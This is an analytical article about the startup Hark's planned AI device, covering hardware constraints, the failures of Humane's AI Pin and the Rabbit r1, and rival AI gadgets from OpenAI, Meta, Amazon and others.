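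A small case also makes sound harder to capture. Software can favor the direction a person's voice comes from by comparing when the sound reaches each of several microphones. If two microphones are 2 centimeters apart, the largest possible difference is about 58 millionths of a second. The loudspeaker is also only centimeters from the microphones, so the software has to subtract the assistant's voice to detect a person interrupting it.

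Hark wants the device to answer "in milliseconds on a battery", according to its job ad for an on-device AI lead. That is realistic for detecting the end of a sentence, but harder for composing a reply. A language model with a billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up half a gigabyte, and the chip has to read nearly all of it to produce each token. If the memory can deliver 10 gigabytes a second, the model produces 20 tokens a second, which is faster than people talk. A model ten times as large would produce only two, too slow for normal speech.

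It would make sense for a Hark device to detect speech, write notes and answer simple requests itself, and to send difficult questions to a server. Handoff would run on its remote computer either way. The device could therefore acknowledge a dinner order at once, but it couldn't place the order faster than the phone app does, or place it at all without a connection.

Chowdhury's dislike of wearables may help, because people will carry a heavier object in a pocket than on a collar. An 8 watt-hour battery, perhaps half the size of a phone's, could keep a device sending sound for 13 hours. A home device can plug into the wall, so battery life isn't a problem.

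### Humane's AI Pin and the Rabbit r1

The Next Web calls Humane's AI Pin the most public cautionary tale of 2024, with the Rabbit r1 close behind. Humane, a startup founded by two former Apple employees, began shipping its pin in April 2024. The pin cost $699 plus $24 a month, or $987 for the first year. It attached to the wearer's clothes, had a camera and a cellular connection, and could project text onto the wearer's palm with a laser.

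Reviewers found that Humane's AI Pin answered slowly and often wrongly, overheated, ran down its battery quickly and projected text that was hard to read in sunlight. Humane had hoped to sell about 100,000 pins in the first year but had only around 10,000 orders by early summer. For part of that summer, customers returned more pins than they bought. Humane also told customers to stop using the pin's charging case because the case's battery could catch fire.

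In February 2025 HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, about half of what investors had put in. At the end of that month Humane shut down the servers, and the pins, which people had bought for $699 less than a year earlier, lost nearly all their functions.

Rabbit's r1 was a small orange handheld with a screen, a scroll wheel and a camera. At $199 with no subscription, it sold much better, passing 100,000 units within months, or about $20 million in sales. The product was still disappointing, and only a minority of buyers were using it on a typical day that autumn, but Rabbit stayed in business and kept updating the software.

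The r1's main promise was much like Handoff's. It was supposed to use services on the owner's behalf, through accounts the owner had signed in to on Rabbit's remote computers. At launch it supported only Spotify, Uber, DoorDash and the image generator Midjourney, and reviewers found that it often failed even with those. A journalist got the r1's software running on an ordinary Android phone, which made it hard to explain why anyone needed the device.

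### The rivals in late 2026

OpenAI's plan is the closest to Hark's, since it also pairs an AI lab with a well-known former Apple designer. OpenAI bought Jony Ive's hardware startup, io, for $6.5 billion in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI executive Chris Lehane expected to have news about a device late in 2026 but didn't promise that it would go on sale by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026).

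By August, OpenAI's smart speaker was expected to launch in 2027. *OpenAI's Rumored Smart Speaker Sounds More Like a... Squirming AI Robot?* (Barr, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the speaker is doughnut-shaped, about the size of a hockey puck, and has moving parts. *OpenAI’s ‘Doughnut-Shaped’ AI Speaker Could Launch in 2027* (Gonzales, 2026) gives a rumored price of $300 to $400. If even OpenAI needs until 2027, Hark's schedule isn't unusually slow. The two companies could also launch home devices in the same year.

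OpenAI already sells one piece of hardware, a $230 keypad for controlling its coding agent, which it made with the keyboard company Work Louder (Gil, 2026, *OpenAI Just Launched Its First Hardware Product*). The keypad is a minor accessory, but Hark has no hardware on sale.

Meta, Apple and Google have concentrated on glasses. Meta already leads that market and has invested $3.5 billion in its eyewear partner, EssilorLuxottica. Curry reported in March that Google was working on glasses and that Apple had paused work on other wearables to finish its own glasses, possibly in 2026. Samsung also planned to launch a pair this year. In January, Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told Axios that shipments of AI glasses could rise from about 10 million a year to 100 million by 2026 or 2027. Qualcomm sells chips for glasses, so his forecast deserves some skepticism.

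Several companies are trying smaller gadgets as well. Amazon, which bought the startup Bee in 2025, introduced two personal AI devices in October, the Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse (Henderson, 2026, *Two Bees or not two Bees, that is the question*). Meta's new wearable resembles a Tamagotchi, the electronic pet of the 1990s (CBS News, *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets*). The phone maker Nothing plans to show an AI device on 8 December that isn't a phone, headphones or a speaker (Henderson, 2026, *Nothing's new device to launch 8 December, but what is it?*).

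Amazon and Google already sell home speakers with AI chatbots, so a Hark home device would enter an established market. A portable device that isn't worn would have fewer direct rivals. That may be an opportunity, but there may also be fewer rivals because nearly everyone already carries a phone.

### Which of the old problems Hark can avoid

Hark has the best answer to the r1's main failure, which was software that couldn't do what the company promised. By releasing Hark Pro first, Hark can find and fix many faults before anyone pays for a device. Handoff can use far more than four services, and it has completed real bookings for an outside tester. But it failed almost a third of the tasks in WebTailBench, and failures would be harder to catch on a device with no screen. A person can check a train's date, price and station at a glance on a phone, while hearing them read aloud takes longer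 and makes a wrong date easier to miss.

Designing the model and the device together should help speed up answers, and it lets Hark choose a model that suits the battery. But Humane also designed its own hardware and software, and its pin still overheated. Hark faces the same limits on battery size and heat. Its engineers have more experience shipping consumer devices than those at most startups, which may help more than joint design.

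Releasing the app first makes the r1's other problem worse for Hark. Hark Pro is free on phones people already own, so a device has to offer something the app can't. All-day listening is the obvious candidate, because phone operating systems restrict what an app can do in the background. But many people may not want a device that listens all day, and their friends may object even more. Leaving out an always-on camera would address only part of the privacy objection.

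Hark hasn't announced a price. The cellular connection and servers cost money every month, so Hark will likely charge some kind of subscription. A $20 monthly fee would add $240 to the first year's cost, slightly less than Humane's $288.

Hark's $700 million makes a sudden shutdown like Humane's less likely in the next year or two, but it doesn't protect a buyer who expects to use the device for five years. Hark could reduce that risk by making notes, alarms and simple answers work without its servers, and by letting owners export their memories. The on-device AI it is hiring for would make this possible, but Hark hasn't promised it.
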